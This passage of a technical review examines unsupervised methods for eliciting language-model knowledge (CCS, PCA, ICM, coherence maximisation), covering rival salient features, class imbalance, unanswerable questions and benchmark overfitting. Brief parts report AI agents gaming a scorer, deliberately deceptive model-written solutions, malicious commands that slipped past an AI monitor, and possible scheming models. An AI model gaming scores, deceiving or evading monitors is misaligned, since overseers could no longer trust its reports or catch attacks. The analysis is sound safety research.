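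- **Random words.** The task was to judge whether a film review was positive. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and k-means became good at telling which word had been added, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.
- **A stated opinion.** Each prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion, which was positive or negative at random. The methods predicted her opinion accurately and failed on the reviews.
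- **An implied opinion.** The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers on new texts about companies, but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate.
- **Prompt wording.** On TruthfulQA, telling the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths raised accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. It is hard to justify one wording over another without gold labels.

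A classifier trained on gold labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers and the unsupervised methods picked out something else.

The random words are the clearest evidence because they carry no information about the reviews. Alice's opinion is less clear evidence because, if everyone copies an expert, her opinion helps predict what the next speaker will say. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her opinion.

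CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Since PCA ignores consistency, this suggests that CCS's consistency requirement has little influence on its results and that both methods mostly find the feature with the largest effect on the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues expect similar problems in methods with more elaborate consistency rules. A model trained on internet text has to predict what people with different politics, cultures and superstitions will write, so it probably represents their beliefs, which can be as consistent as the truth. Collin Burns, a co-creator of CCS, had suggested that features this consistent might be few enough to list, which would let someone identify the model's own knowledge among them. Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many for that.

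### Whether mutual predictability answers the objection

ICM also requires the labels to be mutually predictable. This answers part of the objection, because an arbitrary labelling can have a perfect CCS loss, but the model can't predict each of its labels from the others.

But Alice's opinions and the random words are easy to predict. After a few examples in which "Banana" goes with "True" and "Shed" with "False", a language model should be able to continue the pattern. This table compares three labellings of 100 items, using invented probabilities and ICM's usual weight of α = 50.

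| Labels follow | Assumed probability of each label, given the others | Predictability | Contradictions | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0.50 | −69.3 | 0 | −3,466 |
| The correct answer | 0.85 | −16.3 | 0 | −813 |
| A stated opinion | 0.99 | −1.0 | 0 | −50 |

ICM gives a low score to labels based on a coin toss, but it scores labels based on the stated opinion higher than correct labels. The logical rules don't help, because labels based on the opinion also satisfy them. If the opinion is that response A is better, it follows that response B is worse. Mutual predictability may even favour superficial features, since a model can identify a stated opinion more reliably than it can check a calculation.

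ICM has another advantage over CCS. A base model has learned what "True", "False" and a quality named in the prompt, such as helpfulness, ordinarily mean, so it starts by giving somewhat higher probability to labels that match those meanings. A simpler pattern in the examples may still outweigh this effect. With these numbers, the correct answers would need another 15.3 units of log-probability to score as high as labels that follow the simpler pattern.

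Nobody has tested ICM on data like this. The closest evidence comes from bootstrapped prompting, which uses the same label words as ICM and also chooses labels that fit earlier ones. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, it followed the rival concept on one dataset despite a clear prompt, but on another it was the only method that did not. The prompt's wording therefore seems to help only sometimes.

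### How a coherent labelling can be false

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains that methods like ICM search for the labels that the model can compress most. They do this by maximising coherence, χ, which is the negative of the number of bits needed to encode a set of labels using the model. For example, a labelling to which the model assigns a probability of one in eight takes three bits, so its coherence is −3.

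The theory treats this as a form of regularisation, a preference for simpler solutions that helps prevent overfitting. The pretrained model determines what counts as simple. If true statements in its training text are consistent with one another, a set of true labels should be easier to compress than most sets with errors.

The paper illustrates the idea with an example in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise on both, although it isn't the most popular choice for either food. Similarly, choosing the most coherent answers can correct a model's mistake on one question by using its answers to others, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one that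 fits the rest better.

The paper considers the objection that coherence could lead to a conspiracy theory as easily as to the truth. It argues that pretraining makes most false belief systems incoherent, because they conflict with what the model has learned. It adds that the method succeeds only if the true labelling is more coherent than the average labelling the model would produce by sampling.

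The correct labelling can meet that condition even when another labelling is more coherent. Suppose the correct labels for 100 items have a coherence of −40 bits, the average sampled labelling −60, and the labels that follow a professor's opinion −10. The correct labels meet the condition, but a method that maximises coherence will choose the professor's. A method that samples labellings in proportion to their probability would produce the professor's labels about a billion (2³⁰) times as often as the correct ones. The paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out one best labelling.

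The paper's accuracy guarantee doesn't resolve this problem, because it applies only when coherence is combined with gold labels. For a true labelling at −40 bits and 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is above zero only with at least 172 gold labels, which is more than this example has items. The paper offers only a conjecture and a heuristic argument for why maximising coherence alone should work as well.

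Its experiments gave mixed results. In one, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged solutions that GPT-5 had written to hard maths problems. Some were honest, and others were deliberately wrong but convincing. The model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it judged each solution alone. But the honest ones gained more probability when the model saw them alongside solutions to related problems, so measuring coherence identified the honest solutions where direct judgement failed. The deceptive solutions came from a prompt asking for deception, so they might also have differed in style.

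In the other experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific questions and 4 questions about personal troubles, each time with its other answers in view. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until the answer about photosynthesis called it a "sacred invitation". The researchers say that they chose a setup where the effect was especially clear, and they measured style, not accuracy. Still, the experiment shows that a process that increases coherence can converge on a feature nobody asked for, in this case tone.

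### Scoring each method against two labels

A crossed design can show which feature a method has found. Each item gets one label for the target feature and one for a rival feature, and the experimenter makes sure that neither label predicts the other. If both labels are binary and balanced, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the data. The experimenter then scores the method's predictions against both sets of labels.

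One example test has 400 pairs of maths solutions with a professor's opinion added at random. The method outputs "True" if it rates Response 1 as better.

| | Professor endorses Response 1 | Professor endorses Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 is correct | 95 of 100 labelled "True" | 5 of 100 labelled "True" |
| Response 2 is correct | 95 of 100 labelled "True" | 5 of 100 labelled "True" |

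The method labels 95 + 5 + 5 + 95 = 200 items correctly, or 50%. Its labels match the professor's opinion on 380 items, or 95%, so it has learned a feature very well. A reader who saw only the 50% score would conclude that it had learned nothing. More data or a longer search would probably not change which feature it learns.

The two scores depend on how accurate the method is when the labels agree and when they conflict. Let a be its accuracy on the target where target and rival agree, and b its accuracy on the target where they disagree. Its overall accuracies on the target, T, and on the rival, R, are

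$$T=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad R=\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

Here, a is 0.95 and b is 0.05. Since T + R can't exceed 1.5, a method that scores 95% on the target can score at most 55% on the rival.

Without crossing, the same failure could look like success. If the professor were right about 90% of the problems, a method that followed the professor 95% of the time would score 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% on correctness. Its accuracy would fall on new data where the professor was less reliable. When an experimenter can't separate two labels completely, the items where the labels disagree are the most informative, and the report should give b for those items separately.

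Three precautions make the results easier to interpret:

1. Measure a ceiling for each label by training on its gold labels. A low target score means something different if the model couldn't learn the target from gold labels either.
2. Swap the roles of the two features, asking the model for the rival in a second prompt. If the labels hardly change, the prompt has little control over what the method finds.
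3. For unsupervised probes, treat a rival score far below 50% as a match too, because the probe's direction is arbitrary.

The design can only detect rival concepts that someone has labeled. Answer length, response order, tone and the source of each item are easy to check. If a method scores poorly on the target and on every labeled rival, reading the items it labels most confidently may suggest another concept to test.

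### The stress tests of 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data with rival features. Their two other tests used unbalanced data and questions without objective answers. They used Llama 3.1 8B in all the rival-feature tests, and with every method the model had to judge claims without first writing out its reasoning.

| Method | Source of its answers | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
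| Zero-shot prompt | The question alone | None |
| Random few-shot prompt | Examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | The model's own labels from earlier rounds | None |
| Random probe | A randomly chosen direction in the activations | None |
| CCS probe | Opposite, confident answers to the two versions of a claim | None |
| PCA probe | The direction along which the two versions' differences vary most | None |
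| Easy-to-hard probe | Statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy labels |
| Combined probe | The CCS loss plus the loss on the easy statements | Easy labels |
| Ensembles | The weighted scores of many random probes or PCA directions | None or easy labels |
| Gold few-shot prompt and supervised probe | Correct labels for the task, as ceilings | Gold labels |

The researchers again used gold labels to choose which direction means "true" for the fully unsupervised probes. A real user would not have this help.

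#### Features added to GSM8K

For the maths test, each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution and included the claim that Response 1 was more correct. The researchers added one feature at a time to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Added feature | Change to the prompt | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A sentence says that a professor gave the answer in one of the responses | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
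| Punctuation | One response has extra or altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One response is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The sycophancy result shows that adding a single sentence can seriously worsen the performance of methods that work well on the ordinary dataset, but it doesn't show that they stopped eliciting the model's judgment of correctness. A professor's answer is normally good evidence, so a model that can't check the arithmetic might reasonably rely on it, even though the experimenters had made it worthless as evidence here. To test whether the methods elicited that judgment or just agreement with the professor, an experimenter could add a sentence saying that the professor is right only half the time, or replace the professor with an equally prominent sentence that carries no evidence.

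The published comparison also scores only correctness. If a method's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, it might agree with the professor 70% of the time (a = 0.9, b = 0.5), or only 50% of the time (a = b = 0.7) if the extra sentence merely made the task harder. Scoring the same predictions against the professor's answers would distinguish these cases without new model runs.

#### Two questions about the same text

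The rival features in the other two datasets occur naturally. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one label for factual correctness and an uncorrelated label for political stance. The question in one prompt was whether a statement was factually correct, and in another whether it was left-wing.

When the prompt asked about political stance, every method correctly agreed more with the stance labels than with the factual correctness labels. When it asked about factual correctness, all methods except the ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the stance labels. The prompt named the target clearly, so better instructions alone may not fix the problem.

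The easy-to-hard probe also failed. This is not very surprising, because its training data compared numbers and had no political content, so training did not discourage it from using a direction that also tracks political stance. Including easy political claims, true and false, from both sides would make the test fairer, but the experimenter would first have to guess that politics was the competing concept.

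Part of the LIAR result may come from missing knowledge. A statement's wording often reveals its politics, but checking it can require facts that an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't have. As an invented example, suppose the ceilings were 62% for factual correctness and 90% for stance, and a method scored 58% and 65%. Its labels would match stance more often than factual correctness, but it would have achieved two-thirds of the possible gain over guessing (50%) on facts and only three-eighths on stance. Comparing each score with its own ceiling is therefore fairer than comparing the two scores directly.

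Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, with labels for several kinds of incivility. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Many sexually explicit comments are probably also toxic, and if the two labels overlap, this evidence is weaker than the evidence from LIAR. Accuracy on comments that have only one of the two features would be a better test.

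Canavan and colleagues infer from these results that political stance and toxicity are more salient than factual correctness and sexual explicitness. The pattern across different methods supports this plausible explanation, but it is again an inference from the failures. The ambiguous-prompt measure could test it on both datasets.

Competing salient features can also occur in data where nobody added them. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report low scores on a set of safe and malicious computer commands even when the two classes were balanced. They attribute this partly to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so length did little to separate them, but a method could still pick up on length instead of maliciousness.

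### What ensembling changed

An ensemble combines many probes in the hope that some of them track the target. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 random probes, or the same number of PCA directions, in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no labels and adds the probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if its predictions agree with the current ensemble's on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it doesn't favor truth over other concepts. If the early probes mostly track a rival concept, later ones will align with it.

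The other way gives a probe more weight the better it ranks true statements above false ones among the easy statements about numbers, as measured by AUROC. With the published settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. Combined with 255 probes that perform at chance, it would still hold only about 18% of the total weight.

The PCA ensembles were the only methods that avoided following political stance on LIAR when the prompt asked about facts, but they didn't help on Civil Comments. Mixing many directions could also weaken a competing concept without making the labels much more accurate. A user without gold labels couldn't tell which of the two datasets their own task resembled.

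Two attempts to improve the probes also failed on the sycophancy data. The first rescaled the probes so that none would dominate an ensemble just because its scores varied more, but this lowered accuracy. The second, Cluster-Norm, groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, which should remove differences caused by a rival concept. It made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA.

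The tests leave out ICM and all fine-tuning methods, so they don't show how well the methods with the best published scores would perform on these tasks. LIAR would be a good dataset for testing this. An experimenter could run ICM on the same few hundred statements with each of the two prompts, then score both sets of labels for factual correctness and political stance.

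## Testing with unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

The usual datasets for testing elicitation contain about as many true examples as false ones, and every example has a right answer. Someone searching for rare malicious code can't count on either, because nearly all of the code will be safe and some of it may be too ambiguous for the model to judge. Canavan and colleagues tested label-free and easy-to-hard methods on data that breaks each of these assumptions.

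### Why accuracy misleads when one class is rare

If 1% of command sequences are malicious, a program that calls every sequence safe is 99% accurate and catches nothing. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. To calculate AUROC, compare every true item with every false one and find the share of pairs in which the true item has the higher score. A tie counts as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_T\,n_F}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

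Here i runs over the n_T true items, j runs over the n_F false ones, and s is the method's score. In this invented ranking, "true" means that a sequence is safe:

| Sequence | Safe | Safe | Safe | Malicious | Safe | Safe | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

Three of the five safe sequences score above the malicious one at 0.6, and all five score above the one at −1.2. The method therefore orders 8 of the 10 pairs correctly, so AUROC is 0.8. With a cut-off at zero, it labels five of the seven sequences correctly, or 71%, the same accuracy as a program that calls everything safe.

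If we replace each safe sequence with ten copies, AUROC is still 0.8, because 80 of 100 pairs are in the right order. But the method's accuracy becomes 79%, well below the 96% that the useless program now gets by calling everything safe.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, confirmed this stability with simulated classifiers. They kept each classifier's skill fixed and varied the data from one positive per negative to one per 99 negatives. The median AUROC stayed the same. The area under the precision-recall curve, which many researchers recommend for unbalanced data, changed drastically. (Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of rare items that the classifier catches.)

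McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that that recommendation is mistaken as a general rule. They prove that swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) more near the top. The choice of metric should therefore depend on whether the user cares mainly about the highest-scoring items, not on how rare the positives are. AUROC is a reasonable default for comparing elicitation methods before anyone knows how they will be used.

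However, a detector with a decent AUROC can still be impractical. The table below assumes 10,000 sequences, of which 100 are malicious, and a cut-off that catches 80 of those 100. It also assumes the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | About 5,800 | 1% |
| 0.75 | About 4,500 | 2% |
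| 0.87 | About 2,200 | 3% |
| 0.99 | About 70 | 53% |

For users who can tolerate few false alarms, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false-positive rate, such as 10%, and rescaling it so that random guessing still scores 0.5. A 10% limit would allow 990 false alarms here, so a test for rare threats needs a lower one.

### Training on mostly correct or mostly wrong solutions

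In both imbalance experiments, Canavan and colleagues varied the balance of the training data and measured how well each method ranked examples in a test set containing both classes. On GSM8K, the share of correct solutions in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. CCS and principal-component probes did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was correct.

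The result with wrong solutions surprised the researchers because these probes subtract averages to cancel the effect of the final word, "True" or "False". If every claim is wrong, all the "True" versions are false statements and all the "False" versions are true ones, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth.

A simple model shows how much should remain. Suppose that an activation contains a component d if the statement is true and −d if it is false. If a share q of the claims is correct, the average "True" version contains (2q − 1)d. After the subtraction, correct claims keep 2(1 − q)d and wrong ones keep −2qd. The variance along the truth direction, as a fraction of its value with balanced data, is

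$$4q(1-q)$$

When 99% of the data is correct, only about 4% of the variance is left for an unsupervised probe to find, and at 0% or 100% there is none. This argument predicts failure with both all-correct and all-wrong data, but of the two, only the all-correct data leads to failure.

Canavan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may arise because the wrong solutions vary more than the correct ones. Some contain an absurd step and others a single slip, so the model may represent them as false to different degrees, and that variation would remain after the subtraction. If so, a probe trained only on wrong solutions should give higher scores to those with smaller mistakes, which an experimenter could check by reading them.

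The researchers used gold labels to choose each unsupervised probe's direction, as in their other tests. A user whose examples all come from one class couldn't choose the direction by checking which one ranks the examples better.

### Training on mostly safe commands

The other experiment used sequences of ten bash commands, which are text instructions to a computer. The dataset has 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, with about two safe sequences for each malicious one. The researchers put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set, with no task in both. They then set the share of safe sequences in the training data to 50%, 99% or 100%.

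When 99% or 100% of the data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe with Llama 3.1 70B exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87. That probe trains only on the easy statements about numbers, so the balance of the bash data can't affect it. The same probe scored only 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B, although CCS had reached 0.75 with that model on balanced data.

The difference between 0.87 and 0.67 is too large to be sampling noise. If the test set keeps the two-to-one ratio, it has about 230 malicious sequences, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.02. The true standard error is somewhat larger because several sequences share a task. But a result from one larger model on one dataset doesn't show that easy-to-hard training solves the problem. A user without malicious examples also couldn't tell whether their model would behave like the 70B or the 8B one.

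Imbalance explains only part of the poor scores, since they were already low when the training data was balanced. The dataset also contains a clue unrelated to safety, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could use the difference in style to distinguish some safe sequences from malicious ones without assessing whether the commands were dangerous, so even the low scores may somewhat overstate how well the methods detect danger.

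Canavan and colleagues suggest labeling the training data roughly with a weak classifier, such as a zero-shot prompt, and resampling it until the two predicted classes are equal in size. They didn't test this remedy, and they warn that competing features or ambiguous examples could make the rough labels unreliable.

This remedy also works less well when malicious sequences are rare. Nearly everything flagged by the detector with an AUROC of 0.75 in the table of false alarms is safe, so drawing half of the training set from the sequences it flags and half from the rest would raise the share of malicious sequences from 1% to only about 1.1%. With an AUROC of 0.99, the share would rise to about 27%. Resampling therefore helps most when the rough classifier is already good, and it can't help if the data contains no malicious sequences.

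### Mixing mathematics with political opinions

Burns, Ye and colleagues state that they designed CCS for questions with a well-defined answer. For a question without one, the natural response is to give both versions a probability of 0.5, but the CCS loss penalises this as unconfident. ICM has a similar limitation because its only labels are "True" and "False".

To test how methods handle such questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. The claims came from a collection of typically liberal or conservative statements. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each statement, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and edited the answers so that none was objectively correct or incorrect. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

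The researchers measured AUROC on the mathematics alone, together with a second metric called relative confidence. Let G be the scores on GSM8K and P the scores on the political claims, with means μ_G and μ_P. If X is an equal mixture of the two sets, then

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2$$

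Relative confidence approaches 1 when the political scores cluster tightly around the average maths score. It is 0.5 when the two sets have the same distribution, and it approaches 0 when most of the variance comes from the political scores or from the distance between the two means. The invented scores below show why the test needs both metrics.

| Behaviour | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Political claims | AUROC on maths | Relative confidence |
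|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident only on maths | 4, 4 | −4, −4 | 1, −1 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Equally confident on politics | 4, 4 | −4, −4 | 4, −4 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Separates maths from politics | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | −1, −3 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Guesses on maths | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

In the top row, Var(G) is 16, Var(P) is 1 and the means are equal, so relative confidence is 8/(8 + 0.5), or 0.94. In the third row, both variances are 1 but the means are 4 apart, so the last term of Var(X) is 4 and relative confidence is 0.5/5, or 0.10.

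With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods scored above 0.8 AUROC on the maths questions, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the mean scores for the two subjects are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means that the standard deviation of the political scores is 82% of that of the maths scores. The methods were therefore either nearly as confident about politics as about maths, or they gave the two subjects different average scores.

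Both failures occurred. CCS mostly separated maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident on politics, and Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Political leaning is a consistent way to label the claims, so a method that reuses its own labels can settle on it even when no label is correct. An ensemble of principal-component probes, weighted by performance on the easy statements, had the further problem of ranking the maths solutions less well.

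Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is artificial, and that the large difference between the two kinds of text led some methods to sort examples by source. A real dataset of hard research questions would rarely contain such an obvious divide, so the CCS result may be weak evidence of how CCS would treat ambiguous questions that look like the answerable ones. The overconfidence of bootstrapped prompting is harder to dismiss, because that method treated the political claims like ordinary factual questions instead of sorting examples by source.

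Political claims also test only one reason for uncertainty. The motivating case includes questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, and a method might handle those differently. The right score is also open to some dispute, because the prompt ends with "I think this claim is", and a base model that predicts what writers usually say could reasonably give "True" a high probability for a popular opinion.

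Relative confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a method gives log-odds of ±8 on mathematics and ±4 on politics. Its relative confidence is 0.80 in log-odds but only 0.52 in probabilities, because the probabilities for both subjects are close to 0 or 1. A comparison should use the same kind of score for every method where possible, and state which kind it is.

### Adding both tests to an existing dataset

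An experimenter with gold labels can build the imbalance test by subsampling:

1. Set aside one test set with plenty of examples of both classes, and use it for every condition.
2. Build training sets of equal size that are 0%, 1%, 50%, 99% and 100% true. Include both extremes, since the GSM8K probes failed at only one of them.
3. Repeat each condition with several random draws. A training set of 2,560 examples has only about 26 from the rare class at 99%, so the result may depend on which ones are in it.
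4. Report AUROC, along with the false-positive rate at a stated level of recall.

This test needs two supervised models as ceilings. One is trained on gold labels for the same unbalanced examples, with extra weight on the rare class to make it a strong ceiling. The other is trained on a balanced set of the same size. If the method falls short of both, the lack of labels is probably the problem. If the unbalanced ceiling is also low, the shortage of rare examples is at least partly responsible.

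At 0% and 100%, all the gold labels are the same, so training on them no longer provides a real ceiling. In those conditions, Canavan and colleagues had to use test labels to choose the direction of their supervised probe. The ceiling from balanced data is the right comparison there.

For the unanswerable-question test, the added items should resemble the originals. In a maths dataset, an experimenter could delete a number that the solution needs and claim a particular answer. For example, nobody can work out the change from a £10 note after someone buys three pens of unknown price. Questions about events after the model's training cutoff would test missing knowledge instead. The experimenter should report AUROC on the answerable items, relative confidence, and each of the three terms of Var(X) separately, since a large last term shows that the method has sorted the items by type.

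The supervised methods that set the ceiling for this test have to be trained to express uncertainty about unanswerable questions. Canavan and colleagues trained their supervised probe on gold labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims. In the matching few-shot prompt, they labelled those claims "indeterminate". The probe performed well, so the activations contained enough information to treat the two groups differently. But a probe can reach that target just by recognising political text, so the ceiling is easy to reach on their mixture. Running the probe on the maths problems with missing numbers would show whether the model's activations also indicate that a question has no answer when the wording doesn't reveal this.

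## Choosing benchmarks that do not favour the method

Benchmark choice can make a method look better than it is in two ways. Researchers may test the method on tasks where it was likely to work anyway, such as familiar, balanced datasets in which every question has an answer and correctness is the most salient feature. Or they may start with a reasonable task and revise the method until it scores well there. Careful researchers can do either, even if they use no gold labels in training.

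### Tasks on which the method was likely to work

Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were probably too optimistic because they used such idealised datasets. Their stress tests support this: no method they tried performed reliably when a dataset lacked one of these properties.

Some selection happens before an experimenter picks a dataset. The ETHICS dataset, for example, excludes scenarios that annotators disagreed on too much, so it does not test a method on the most contested questions.

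A dataset can also favour a method by matching one of its assumptions. Burns and colleagues approximately balanced the classes in all 22 of their language tasks. Their confidence loss converts the student's probabilities into "True" and "False" labels with a cut-off set so that exactly half of each batch counts as "True". If only 1% of the examples were true, at least 49% of these labels would be wrong. Burns and colleagues report that choosing the cut-off this way had little effect in most settings but helped significantly in a few. For unbalanced data, they advise estimating the proportion of true examples from the weak model's predictions.

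### Silent failure

Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised elicitation can fail silently on tasks without gold labels, because the person using it gets no complaints that would reveal the errors. A company with a bad spam filter, by contrast, soon hears from its users, whose complaints serve as labels.

The remaining signals can all look good even when a method has failed. A CCS probe that tracks a random word can have a very low loss, and several methods can agree because they found the same rival feature. Checking only the cases that a detector flags reveals its false alarms but not the violations it missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records describe real violations. If a detector flags 50 records and investigators confirm 40, they would know that 80% of its flags were correct, but not that it had missed 60 violations. Even this limited check assumes that people can recognise a violation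 once it is pointed out.

Planting known violations among the records would help a little. If a detector catches all 20 planted violations, its miss rate for violations of that kind is below 14% with 95% confidence. But people can plant only the kinds of violation they can think of, and the detector could still miss other kinds.

### The case for easy tasks

A method that can't find the correct answers on an easy task, where correctness is salient and the classes are balanced, has little chance on harder data. Easy tasks also help in interpreting stress tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues used GSM8K for one of their imbalance tests because the methods were known to do well on it under ideal conditions, so a drop could be attributed to the imbalance. Scores on the bash commands were already low with balanced data, so imbalance had less room to lower them.

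How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how often good and bad methods would each produce it. The table uses invented pass rates and assumes a 30% chance, before any testing, that a method works on the real task.

| Test | Pass rate if the method works | Pass rate if it doesn't | Chance it works after a pass | Chance it works after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
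| Similar to the real task | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Extreme | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

Passing the easy test is only weak evidence that a method would work in practice, though failing it is informative. Most methods fail the extreme test whether or not they would work in practice, so failing it is much less informative than passing it.

Stress tests can be biased against a method, since their designers look for conditions that cause failure. Canavan and colleagues' bash-command data may be harder than they intended because of how they selected the attacks. The data comes from an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B monitored another model's commands for suspicious behaviour. If a command looked too suspicious, the system drew replacements, and it stopped the attack if all the candidates looked highly suspicious. Canavan and colleagues kept only the attacks that succeeded, so every malicious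 sequence in their data had already got past Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested elicitation methods on that same model with a similar prompt, which may be one reason their easy-to-hard probe did so much better with the 70B model. The selection is realistic in one respect, because a second detector is most needed for attacks that the first one missed. But the low scores with the 8B model don't show how well these methods would detect malicious commands in general.

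Developers of elicitation methods have also published their methods' failures. Wen, Ankner and colleagues deserve credit for including the poem task, although no label-free method could have passed it.

Burns and colleagues made their weak supervisor trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated the weak label. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. They also trained students on several sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but had errors on different examples, such as the longest questions or a random selection, and the students' results varied widely. They point out that researchers could easily get good results by choosing the right kind of errors, such as random noise, but that human errors probably look quite different.

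Canavan and colleagues apply the same caution to their own datasets. A method that passes all their tests could still meet unforeseen difficulties in real use, and its failure could again go unnoticed. They also mention, but don't test, scheming models, which might deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit what they know.

### Averages over favourable and unfavourable cases

Newer evaluations apply elicitation to other kinds of task but do not necessarily add these difficulties. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, from June 2026, tests ICM on four datasets of opinions and preferences. Its main experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers chose for the label search because earlier work had found it worked well. On three datasets, ICM's labels were about as useful as gold labels. On the fourth, the model writes open-ended answers on behalf of a political group,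 and a language model scores how well they represent that group. Answers prompted with ICM's examples scored 4.29 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those prompted with gold examples. The researchers count this as a match too.

The results for individual groups are less even. On the 13-country survey, ICM's labels brought no significant gain over zero-shot prompting for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy fell for Brazil but rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan. On the survey of American political groups, accuracy rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. A researcher who tested only two or three countries could have reported a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which they picked.

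The choice of model matters in the same way. The researchers repeated the experiments with six models on the four datasets, and ICM beat gold labels in 8 of the 24 combinations. Because they published all 24 results, readers can see that the method's performance depends on the model, which results from Llama 3.1 70B alone would not have shown.

### Revising a method until it scores well

Anyone who develops a method tries versions and keeps the ones that score well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues automated this process on the chat-preference task from their weak-to-strong testbed. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed training methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings. A remote server returned the PGR of each submission. The best human-tuned method had reached 0.23, and after five days the agents reached 0.97. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.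 The agents also gamed the scorer in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

The researchers acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect made their test set a validation set, meaning data that people use to choose between versions of a method. Scores on such data tend to be too high, by an amount that depends on the kind of search.

Picking the best-scoring of many methods inflates the measured PGR by only a limited amount. Suppose the agents had tried 1,000 methods that all had a true PGR of 0.23, and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05. The best would score about 0.39 on average, so this kind of luck can't explain a PGR of 0.97.

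A search that builds on earlier scores can overfit much more. If 1,000 classifiers guessed at random on 1,000 balanced test items, the best of them would score about 55%. If someone then reversed the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and took a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote would score about 79% on those items and 50% on new ones. The classifiers have no skill, but each score contains a little information about the test labels, and the vote combines it.

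Ordinary research is usually less damaging than this. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers reused a benchmark and overfitted less than worst-case theory predicts. Its own explanation involves compression. A method that someone can describe briefly has little room to store facts about individual test items. If a description takes b bits in a language fixed beforehand, then with 95% confidence the accuracy on n test items overstates the true accuracy by at most

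$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln 20}{2n}}$$

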